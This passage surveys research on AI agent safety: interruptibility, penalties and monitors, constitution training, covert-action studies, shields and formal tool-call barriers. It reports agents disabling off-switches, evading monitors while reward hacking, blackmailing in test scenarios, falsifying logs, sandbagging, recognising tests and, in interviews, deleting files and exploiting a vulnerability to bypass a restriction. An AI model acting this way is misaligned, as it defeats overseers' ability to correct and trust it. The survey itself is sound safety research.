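An operator who sees an agent doing harm needs to be able to stop it. But an interrupted agent gets less reward, so training can teach it to prevent interruptions. In one of the grid worlds, the path to the goal crosses a cell that stops the agent half the time, and a button on a detour turns the interruption off. The direct route earns 42 points if the agent isn't stopped and roughly −100 if it is, an average of about −29. The detour always earns 38.

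In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed what they called safe interruptibility, meaning that an agent learns neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. In their scheme the operator overrides the agent's actions for a while. Whether this affects what the agent learns depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. Compare the targets that two well-known algorithms use:

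Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

If the operator forces a poor action, the Sarsa target drops and the agent learns to avoid the places where this happens. The Q-learning target uses the value of the best next action whatever the operator did, so the interruption doesn't lower the target or teach the agent to avoid those places.

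The grid-world results fitted the theory. Leike and colleagues found that A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, once they had changed its code to record the forced action instead of the one it had chosen. GRPO, the algorithm in the Countdown-Code experiments, belongs to the same broad family as A2C, so we can't assume that current language-model agents have the same protection as Rainbow.

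*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps earning reward. The agent then has nothing to gain from disabling the switch that interrupts it, as long as it cannot tell the simulation from the real world.

Side-effect penalties can also help prevent an agent from avoiding shutdown, since doing so greatly changes what it can achieve. In tests by Turner and colleagues, an agent that planned several steps ahead with a perfect model of its world left its off-switch alone. A version that learned without such a model disabled the switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and missed most of the delayed effect.

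A good score on the off-switch test does not prove that an agent accepts interruption. In the language-model version, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score of 41. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. It entered the cell, was shut down, and concluded that the object "must have been picked up." The same model might behave differently if it understood what the cell does.

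### Behaviour the penalty cannot detect

Every method described so far trains the agent against the penalty as written. The agent is not penalized for behavior the penalty doesn't cover, as when OpenAI's hiders pushed the seekers around with a box.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, measured this effect in the Countdown-Code environment. Their monitor detected one hack, replacing the test with one that always passes, but missed others, such as removing the check that each number appears only once. Before reinforcement learning, their model removed that check in 1.6 percent of attempts. After training with a penalty on flagged hacks, the model no longer replaced the test, but it removed the check in about 26 percent of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have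 seen no hacking. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail like this, and did not measure how often it happens in practice.

A defender of penalties can argue that the monitor was too narrow. Comparing the files, as Khalifa and colleagues suggest, would have caught both hacks. A company may also discover a fraud weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money, and can add that kind of payment to the penalty before the next round of training. The penalty then covers more harmful behaviour, though the retrained agent may find another kind that it still leaves out.

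Ward and colleagues keep the monitor's output out of the reward. They add two sets of parameters to the model, let attempts flagged by the monitor change only one set, and delete that set after training. Hacking of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. However, the method often reduces performance more than a penalty does, and it fails if what the deleted set learned from flagged hacks has little in common with the unflagged hacks. Developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and some for this method.

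The cost signal can also be wider. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with many imperfect overseers, such as smaller models or simple checks. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious default, such as handing the decision to a person. The penalty is the sum of the differences, so the overseers need not agree on what the agent should do. The agent takes the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty, and after each action the system updates the weight:

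λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

ℓ is the observed loss, between 0 and 1, and α is the tolerated average. This is the same Lagrangian update, but it continues while the agent is in use. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays within α even if conditions change, provided that enough caution would eventually prevent the losses. On coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was working against them, and the measured loss rates came close to the targets.

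The proof covers only observed losses. A harmful action that nobody notices is recorded as ℓ = 0, the same as a harmless one. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, each unnoticed harm therefore lowers λ by 0.05 and makes the system slightly less cautious.

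## Rules and values taught to language-model agents

A supplier could split one order into two invoices of 9,000 euros each, and neither the invoice agent's written rules nor a penalty based on them would prevent it. A human clerk who knew why large payments need approval would probably ask about the two invoices anyway. Developers of language models try to give their models this kind of judgement by writing down how the model should behave, often with reasons, and training it on the text. They hope it will then also behave well in situations the text doesn't mention.

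### From a written text to trained behaviour

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its text a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Neither text is a safeguard by itself. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that the step from reading a rule to acting on it is part of the learned policy, so training has to produce that step. Developers combine several kinds of training. Anthropic uses the first three below in roughly the order listed, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why*.

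1. Documents. A language model writes thousands of articles and stories about the text and about AI systems that live up to it. The developer trains the new model on them in the same way as on ordinary text from the internet.
2. Example answers. A model drafts answers to difficult cases and revises them against the text. The developer then trains the new model to imitate the revised answers.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model responds to further cases, and each response gets a score for how well it fits the text. The score often comes from a preference model, a network that has learned from comparisons which of two answers people prefer.
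4. Reasoning about the rules. The developer trains the model to work through the relevant rules before it answers or acts. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, the training documents set out the possible consequences of answering a request, and the model learns from reasoning that leads up to the answer.

Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to pick good example answers, the results were worse than when they simply checked that the model had not misbehaved. They believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour by an AI acting on its own.

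### What carried over in Anthropic's experiments

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used this scenario and two others, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. All three are pressure tests, in which breaking a rule would help the agent reach its target, though nobody asks it to do so. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training on text had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

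Researchers first had Claude generate dilemmas that were near-copies of the tests, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. This barely helped. They then generated answers with an added instruction telling the model to think about its role, be open and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instruction before training. The model declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss its reasons in the new set.

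The most efficient data instead consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and nothing to gain.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Millions of tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
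| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour | 30 | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Most of the benefit of the advice data came from a step in which Claude was given the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

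The advice data also did best on a broader automated audit, whose tests did not resemble the training. Near-copies helped much less there. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such near-copies. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky for broad failures because much of the problem remains after the test stops detecting it.

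The effects of training on documents also carried over to new situations. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also made scores on the pressure tests improve faster, even though the model never needed those tools.

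Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was conversations without tools, so in a dramatic scenario with tools, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from earlier training text, including science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it.

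Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how its models work internally, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The near-copies are a clear case of this, so the two accounts agree that a model can behave well on a familiar test without behaving well elsewhere. They differ in emphasis on whether broader training solves the problem. Kutasov and colleagues show that the effects of broader training can carry over to particular tests that differ from the training, but it could still often fail in other situations. Lindsey was presumably taking their methods into account, however, since Anthropic had used them in every production model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentions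 recent incidents in which Claude and other systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

### Evidence from other training runs

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) added a small share of conversations about traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement-learning run. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one given the same amount of training without those conversations. The gains extended to subjects outside the added training. A model that practised good behaviour only in conversations about health also improved on tests of deception and reward hacking, and one trained without any health or science examples gave better health answers.

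Korbak, Raymond and colleagues got a far weaker result from training on documents, reported in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They were scaling up an approach from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which attributes some bad behaviour to stories about dangerous AI in a model's training text. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on about 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the good action, another on the same number in which AIs chose the bad one, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

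On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on examples of well-behaved AIs and the one trained on examples of badly behaved AIs mostly scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three versions did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on examples of failures may make a model learn good behaviour faster later, but they have no firm explanation.

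OpenAI's result does not refute Anthropic's, because the experiments differed in at least two ways that could matter. Anthropic's documents explained a constitution and the reasons behind it, whereas OpenAI's described fictional AIs making choices. To check whether the effect lasted, Anthropic followed the documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, which has a similar aim to the documents. OpenAI's later training included no safety training. The OpenAI setup may be the closer comparison for an invoice agent that will later learn from thousands of accounting tasks.

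Targeted training can generalize further when the failure is already well understood. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, people had already identified and measured all ten failures, so the agents had defined targets.

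### Training against covert rule-breaking

An agent that breaks rules openly is easier to correct than one that hides its violations. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. They wrote principles against such behaviour and trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about them before acting.

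The researchers then put the model into situations where it could gain by acting covertly. In one, it has to record measurements that exceed a permitted threshold, and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it gets an impossible programming task, and the researchers check whether it claims to have finished. In a third, it learns that a high score on a set of questions would have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing some of its abilities.

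Baum and colleagues report that covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent of cases during training, though rare serious failures remained. Over the same training, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. The study's researchers had found that o3 misbehaved at different rates depending on whether it believed it was being tested. They therefore doubted that the whole drop reflected better behavior, since some of it could have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

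Stated suspicion of being tested is probably too rare to explain most of the drop in covert actions. It occurred in only 4.5 percent of cases after training, while covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and these figures don't measure how often that happens.

Later work by Bronson Schoen, who led the 2025 study, and Jenny Nitishinskaya makes the drop harder to interpret. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), they studied an earlier stage of o3's training, meant only to make the model more capable. At the start of that stage, o3 remarked on being tested in 2 percent of alignment tests, and by the end it did so in 20.6 percent, so a model can start to do this without any safety training. They also tracked "metagaming", a wider category covering any reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight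 that lie outside the scenario, and compared the model at the end of that stage with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour at release | Metagaming before | Metagaming at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance, with no goal given | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two possible explanations for the later training's apparent success in the log test. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. They were still working on a way to distinguish between the two. In the underperformance test, the same period of training made both figures worse, so a single average across the tests would have hidden a failure that was becoming more common.

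### Shallow Beliefs

If training on documents changes what a model believes, a developer might use it to protect the model against harm from later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reward hacking. Earlier research had found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as helping malicious users or undermining oversight. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

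A known countermeasure is to tell the model, in its instructions during training, that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the habit spreads much less, apparently because cheating no longer goes against what the developer wants. This only works if the developer controls the training. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could have the same effect in advance.

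Researchers generated about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary text, then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. They repeated the reinforcement learning four times with the document-trained model and five times for each comparison without the documents. They then measured misbehaviour with simulated conversations and two pressure tests, including one where the model could frame a colleague.

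The documents had the intended effect on what the model wrote. It described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debates. It also approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined misbehaviour measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Models that received the instruction during training scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

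Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing association. Llama had presumably learned from ordinary text that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, and the new documents may even have strengthened that link by mentioning the subject so often. To test whether documents could steer later learning at all, the researchers wrote another set that linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link that was not strong in the original model. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave moral reasoning based on consequences much more often.

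That control shows that documents can affect what a model learns later, but it does not prove why the first set failed. The two sets differed in other ways besides whether an association already existed, and the experiment used one model, one training environment and far less text than a large company could use. A larger or more specific set of documents might do better.

Kutasov and colleagues found that models that knew Claude's constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggested that testing this knowledge might help developers check trained values. But Jose and Stastny found that a model's stated views, even well-defended ones, did not predict how it would behave after further training. A company that asks its invoice agent about fraud and gets excellent answers has therefore learned little about how the agent will behave after another month of training on fast payments.

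### Where trained norms help and where they fall short

Baum and colleagues argue that better data cannot fix the underlying problem. Under a human rule against betraying a confidence, closing a deal is not a reason to betray it. They say reinforcement learning can only turn such a rule into a penalty, like the λ for a forbidden payment, and a large enough gain outweighs any penalty. In Countdown-Code, for instance, a penalised hack still earned more reward than an honest failure.

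Training also penalises only the violations that somebody notices. Baum and colleagues imagine an email agent that could close a deal by revealing a confidential message. One version of the agent never reveals it, and another reveals it only when nobody will notice. If a reviewer would catch the leak, both versions keep the message secret and get the same reward. If the reviewer would miss it, the second version closes the deal and gets a larger reward. Training therefore favours the second version, and does so more strongly when the reward for closing deals is bigger. Developers can weaken this effect by also rewarding honest reports that a task can't be done.

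This argument concerns what the reward favours, and Baum and colleagues do not claim that every trained model behaves like the second version. They also accept that example answers and documents assign no penalty to a violation, so this part of the argument does not apply to the methods that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues. Baum and colleagues' other objection does apply to those methods: no training data show how a model behaves when a violation would go unnoticed, and a test cannot settle this if the model may have recognised it as a test.

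The argument does not establish how often trained norms fail, and the experiments are more informative on that question. They show that training can improve behaviour in situations unlike the training data, sometimes by a lot, but that similar-looking methods can have no effect. So far, developers have had to run tests to find out whether a method worked. After scores on the original blackmail scenarios had improved, researchers publishing with Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a code change in other simulated workplaces. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered.

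Baum and colleagues recommend making a forbidden action unavailable when no gain should outweigh the rule against it and developers can specify the action in advance. The company can enforce the invoice agent's list of approved suppliers this way, so it does not need to rely on the agent's values there. It could not block the order split into two 9,000-euro invoices, because nobody thought of that case when writing the rules. A trained norm might lead the agent to ask a person about such an order, and the company can estimate how often it would by testing the agent on split orders it has never seen.

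## Barriers placed around the learned policy

A barrier that enforces the invoice agent's list of approved suppliers is outside the policy. The most precise kind of barrier is the shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect.

Formally, a shield σ gives each state s a set of allowed actions:

σ(s) ⊆ A(s)

In state s, the shield σ lets the agent take only those available actions in A(s) that are also in σ(s). This definition does not depend on the policy, so the same shield can be used with an untrained agent, the trained one and a later replacement.

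### Building a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that builds shields for simulated environments. The construction has five steps.

1. Model. Engineers write down the states, the actions and the probability of each next state. They can leave out anything that has no bearing on safety.
2. Safety property. They state what must not happen, such as the agent entering lava.
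3. Risk. For every action in every state, a program calculates the probability of eventually breaking the property if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can.
4. Threshold. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most δ. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones.
5. Enforcement. The agent either sees only the allowed actions, or chooses freely and has a forbidden choice replaced by a safe one, such as braking. Replacement works with any learning algorithm but can bias what the agent learns.

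The formula for the third step is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from there.

An invented field has three rows beside a pool of lava. The far row is dry, but the middle and edge rows are wet, and every move from them has a 0.1 chance of sliding the agent one row towards the lava instead of where it meant to go. The safest move from either wet row is away from the lava. The lowest possible risks of entering the lava are therefore V(edge) = 0.1 + 0.9 × V(middle) and V(middle) = 0.1 × V(edge), or about 0.110 and 0.011. The other risks can be calculated from these two.

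| Agent's row | Move away from the lava | Move along the row | Move towards the lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far (dry) | not possible | 0 | 0.011 |
| Middle | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.110 |
| Edge | 0.110 | 0.199 | 1 |

With δ at 0.05, the agent may walk along the middle row but may not step to the edge. If it slides to the edge, no action meets the threshold, and the shield allows only the move away from the edge. With δ at 0.015, the agent may enter the middle row but must leave immediately. With δ at 0.01, it must stay on the dry row.

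Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on slippery tiles beside lava. The shields kept the agent at a minimum distance from the lava, and it fell in only a few times during training. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, despite a one-point penalty for each fall.

### Small risks add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the agent makes 50 moves along the middle row. Each move has a 0.1 chance of a slide to the edge, and the escape from there has a 0.1 chance of ending in the lava. The risk of ending in the lava is therefore 1 percent per move and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent, over all 50 moves. The total is this high even though every move along the row is within the threshold and the shield allows only the safest available move at the edge.

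*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can, in general, limit the total risk and otherwise leave the agent alone. In the paper's counterexample, a coin toss sends the agent into the left or the right room, each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the limit on fatal outcomes is 50 percent. A policy that uses the fatal door in only one room, whichever it is, stays within the limit. A shield that allows both such policies must allow both fatal doors, but a policy that uses both always ends in a fatal outcome.

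When the agent is in the left room and tries to go through the fatal door, the shield may interfere with a permitted policy by stopping the agent. But if it lets the agent through, it has to block the fatal door in the right room, which interferes with the other permitted policy. The shield observes only one room in each run, so it cannot determine what the agent would have done in the other.

Heck and colleagues offer two compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it didn't take, and a pessimistic shield assumes the worst. In one of their examples, the risk limit is 0.2, the safest policy has a risk of 0.1 and the riskiest has a risk of 0.271. An agent that mixes a risky and a safe first action equally adds 0.045 to the minimum risk. The optimistic shield allows this because the limit is 0.1 above the minimum. The pessimistic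 shield requires the agent's choices to have first lowered the risk by 0.071 from the maximum. They have lowered it by only 0.0405, so the shield intervenes. In experiments, the pessimistic shield was as strict as one that tolerates no risk at all, while the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. The optimistic shield also does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

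Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the problem by having the agent submit, along with each action, a division of its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. Before the coin toss, the agent could give the left room the whole allowance and the right room none, and the shield would then enforce that division. Under mild assumptions, this shield admits only safe policies and can admit any safe policy. The proof by Heck and colleagues still holds, because it concerns shields that get no information from the agent beyond its actions.

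### When the model comes from data

The lava calculation needed the 0.1 chance of sliding. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note that enforcing an absolute rule requires knowing only which changes of state are possible, not how likely they are. Their agents have limited sensors, so the shield has to keep track of every state the agent might be in. The number of possible sets of such states grows exponentially with the number of states. Carr and colleagues split the environment into parts and built a smaller shield for each, which let them handle environments about a hundred times larger than comparable methods could.

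Once the rule tolerates some risk, the probabilities matter, and engineers usually have to estimate them. Suppose the true probability of sliding on a wet row is 0.1, but engineers watch 20 moves there and see only one slide. They would see one or none 39 percent of the time. Their point estimate, the single most likely value, is 0.05. A shield built on this estimate calculates the risk of walking along the middle row as 0.005 and allows it under a threshold of 0.01, although the real risk is 0.021.

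A robust shield allows an action only if its risk is acceptable under every model consistent with the data. If the agent has slid once in 20 moves, a standard 95 percent interval for the probability of sliding runs from about 0.001 to 0.25. At 0.25, stepping onto the middle row carries a risk of almost 0.08, so the shield keeps the agent on dry ground. It would do so even with a risk threshold of 0.02, although the step's true risk is within that limit. After 2,000 moves with 200 slides, the top of the interval is about 0.114 and the calculated risk of the step falls to 0.014, so the shield would allow the step under the 0.02 threshold.

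Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches on a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman maze, each in two versions. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently violated the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met the threshold whenever they could be built. They earned less with few samples but came close to a shield built on the true probabilities as the data grew. In the slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a robust shield. The safety figures come from three training runs with 15 test episodes per measurement, which is enough to expose large violations but would miss rare ones.

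In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) built robust shields using only a fixed set of old records. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, agents trained on little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. In their Pacman maze, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run.

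Another option is to keep updating the model while the agent learns. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The shield calculated risk over a limited number of future steps, and that number mattered a great deal. In their "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in.

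| Steps the shield looked ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The crossroads shield gave no more protection at 75 steps than at 6. In the gravity task, shielding reduced the reward more gradually, until almost none was left at 200 steps. But an unshielded agent trained with a penalty for crashing ended 99.2 percent of its gravity episodes unsafely.

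Robust shields were not always safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, 8.3 percent of episodes with the standard robust shield were unsafe, although its threshold was 5 percent. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered a lot of data there. Other routes looked riskier only because the agent had seldom tried them, so the shield held it to the first one. They let the agent ignore the shield during the 5 percent of training steps in which it explores at random, because it otherwise tended to stop looking once the shield had approved one route.

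### Barriers for language-model agents

Nobody can list the states of a company's inbox and accounts, let alone their probabilities. Barriers around a language-model agent therefore mostly apply fixed rules to what the agent is about to do. For the invoice agent, the main kinds would be these:

| Barrier | Example | What a proof can establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | The bank login reaches only approved suppliers | The agent cannot pay anyone else through that login | The list contains a fraudster's account |
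| Check on each tool call | A payment must match one unpaid invoice | The program applies the rule correctly to its data | The data or the rule is wrong |
| Human approval | A person confirms invoices above 10,000 euros | No such payment goes out without a recorded approval | The person approves a fraud |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | A model flags emails that try to give the agent orders | Very little, if the filter is learned | The filter misses an attack or flags a normal email |

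Learned filters remain in use because ordinary programs cannot interpret natural language. *MENTOR* (2026) contrasts guard models, which can interpret instructions and tool outputs, with deterministic guards, which cannot but always give the same answer to the same input. MENTOR combines a deterministic check with a component that labels tool outputs for it. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the earlier system GuardAgent leaves the judgement to a separate language model, while ShieldAgent applies logical rules whose conditions may come from either a program or a model. A system that combines rules with a model can apply the rules correctly and still make the wrong decision, for example because the model misread an email. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) therefore uses "certified" only relative to fixed conditions or stated statistical assumptions, and explicitly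 excludes "universal semantic safety".

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every proposed tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. A call goes through only if a rule permits it, it meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation runs without error. Missing data therefore leads to a refusal. The system takes its facts from the company's records, so the agent can't get a refund through by asserting that the customer agreed. The customer has to confirm that exact action, and the confirmation works only once.

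A proof shows that the checking program follows the formal meaning of the policy. The program was then tested with five language models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, using 45 rules for 43 tools. Without the barrier, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, compared with none when the barrier was in place.

After a refusal, the system can report which rule the agent broke, and the agent can correct the call and continue the task. Sankar and colleagues also tried automatic replacement, much like a shield's. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, a program can offer 40 instead and prove that the policy permits it. In a replay of past refusals, the program found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed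 because of a wrong value. The running system does not use automatic replacement yet.

### What barriers cost

In the customer-service tests, agents without a barrier completed 72.7 percent of tasks. Agents that received plain refusals completed 68.9 percent, and agents that received explanations completed 70.9 percent. The difference between 70.9 and 72.7 percent was not statistically significant.

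A tighter barrier interfered far more with harmless tasks. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks in which the user directly asked for something harmful fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because many of those tasks required a change. Telecom customers' harmless requests required no changes, and the agents handled them as well as before.

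The burden of a shield can fall mainly on harmless work. In a small experiment reported in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a shield around a language model refused 4.6 calls per harmless episode and 2.4 per episode that contained an attack. In a larger experiment with a scripted planner, the shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

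Some checks improve an agent's task success as well as its safety. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short programs that inspect an agent's call and the current database before the call goes through. On a benchmark that scores the final state of the database, they raised both, because the calls they stopped would have corrupted the data beyond recovery. A wrong payment often can't be undone either, so a check on the invoice agent could easily save more work than it causes.

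The burden a barrier imposes also affects whether it stays in place. In field tests of automatically written rules, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) found that rules that were too narrow led developers to disable the protection entirely.

### What builders of coding agents reported

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations about how they build software-engineering agents. The interviews took place between February and May 2026 and lasted 60 to 75 minutes each. The researchers sorted the transcripts into themes and sent the draft findings to 15 of the interviewees. All eight who replied agreed with the findings, which 80 other practitioners then rated in a survey.

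Some teams knew about risks but avoided safeguards that might slow their agents down. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one interviewee said. Another described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When the sub-agents' contexts overflowed, they lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. In a third account, an agent in a live system was not supposed to broadcast messages. It spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction.

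Lyu and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt can guide an agent but cannot reliably enforce a limit. They recommend enforcing serious limits below the prompt, where the agent's text has no effect, by intercepting tool calls, granting only the access the task needs, running the agent in an isolated environment, and requiring explicit human authorisation. In the survey, 80.8 percent of respondents rated this advice effective.

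That figure measures opinion. Nobody compared incident rates with and without such barriers, and the incidents are recollections from 20 interviewees, 15 of whom worked for large technology companies. The deleted directory is still good evidence for the advice, because an agent without permission to delete those files could not have deleted them even if it forgot its instructions. The broadcast incident is less clear. The agent needed a vulnerability to get past the restriction, so the restriction was apparently already a technical one.

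### Why a proved barrier still needs testing

There is a good argument for exempting a proved barrier from testing. A proof about a shield covers every policy, including strategies nobody has thought of, which no number of trials can do. Retraining the agent can undo a penalty or a trained norm, but it does not weaken the proof.

But the proof holds only for the modelled environment and the stated property. OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena had walls that ramps could pass through at the right angle. In a model with solid walls, one could have correctly proved that no ramp can leave the arena, but the hiders would still have pushed the ramps out. More data does not fully solve this because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, samples alone cannot distinguish an impossible event from one that has not yet occurred. Their method therefore needs either a list of the possible transitions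 or an assumption about how rare a transition can be.

The property can also be too narrow. In the customer-service tests, the barrier let through no tool call that its rules forbid. A language model acting as judge still found breaches of the written policy in 5.6 percent of episodes, down from 9.7 percent without the barrier, because the formal rules covered only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. The judge may also have flagged some episodes by mistake, since it could overlook evidence available to the barrier.

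A correct shield can still fail because of how engineers use it. Heck and colleagues prove that one of their methods is safe when it updates the shield between episodes. Updating the shield at every step instead can allow an unsafe policy, even though each shield in the sequence is safe on its own.

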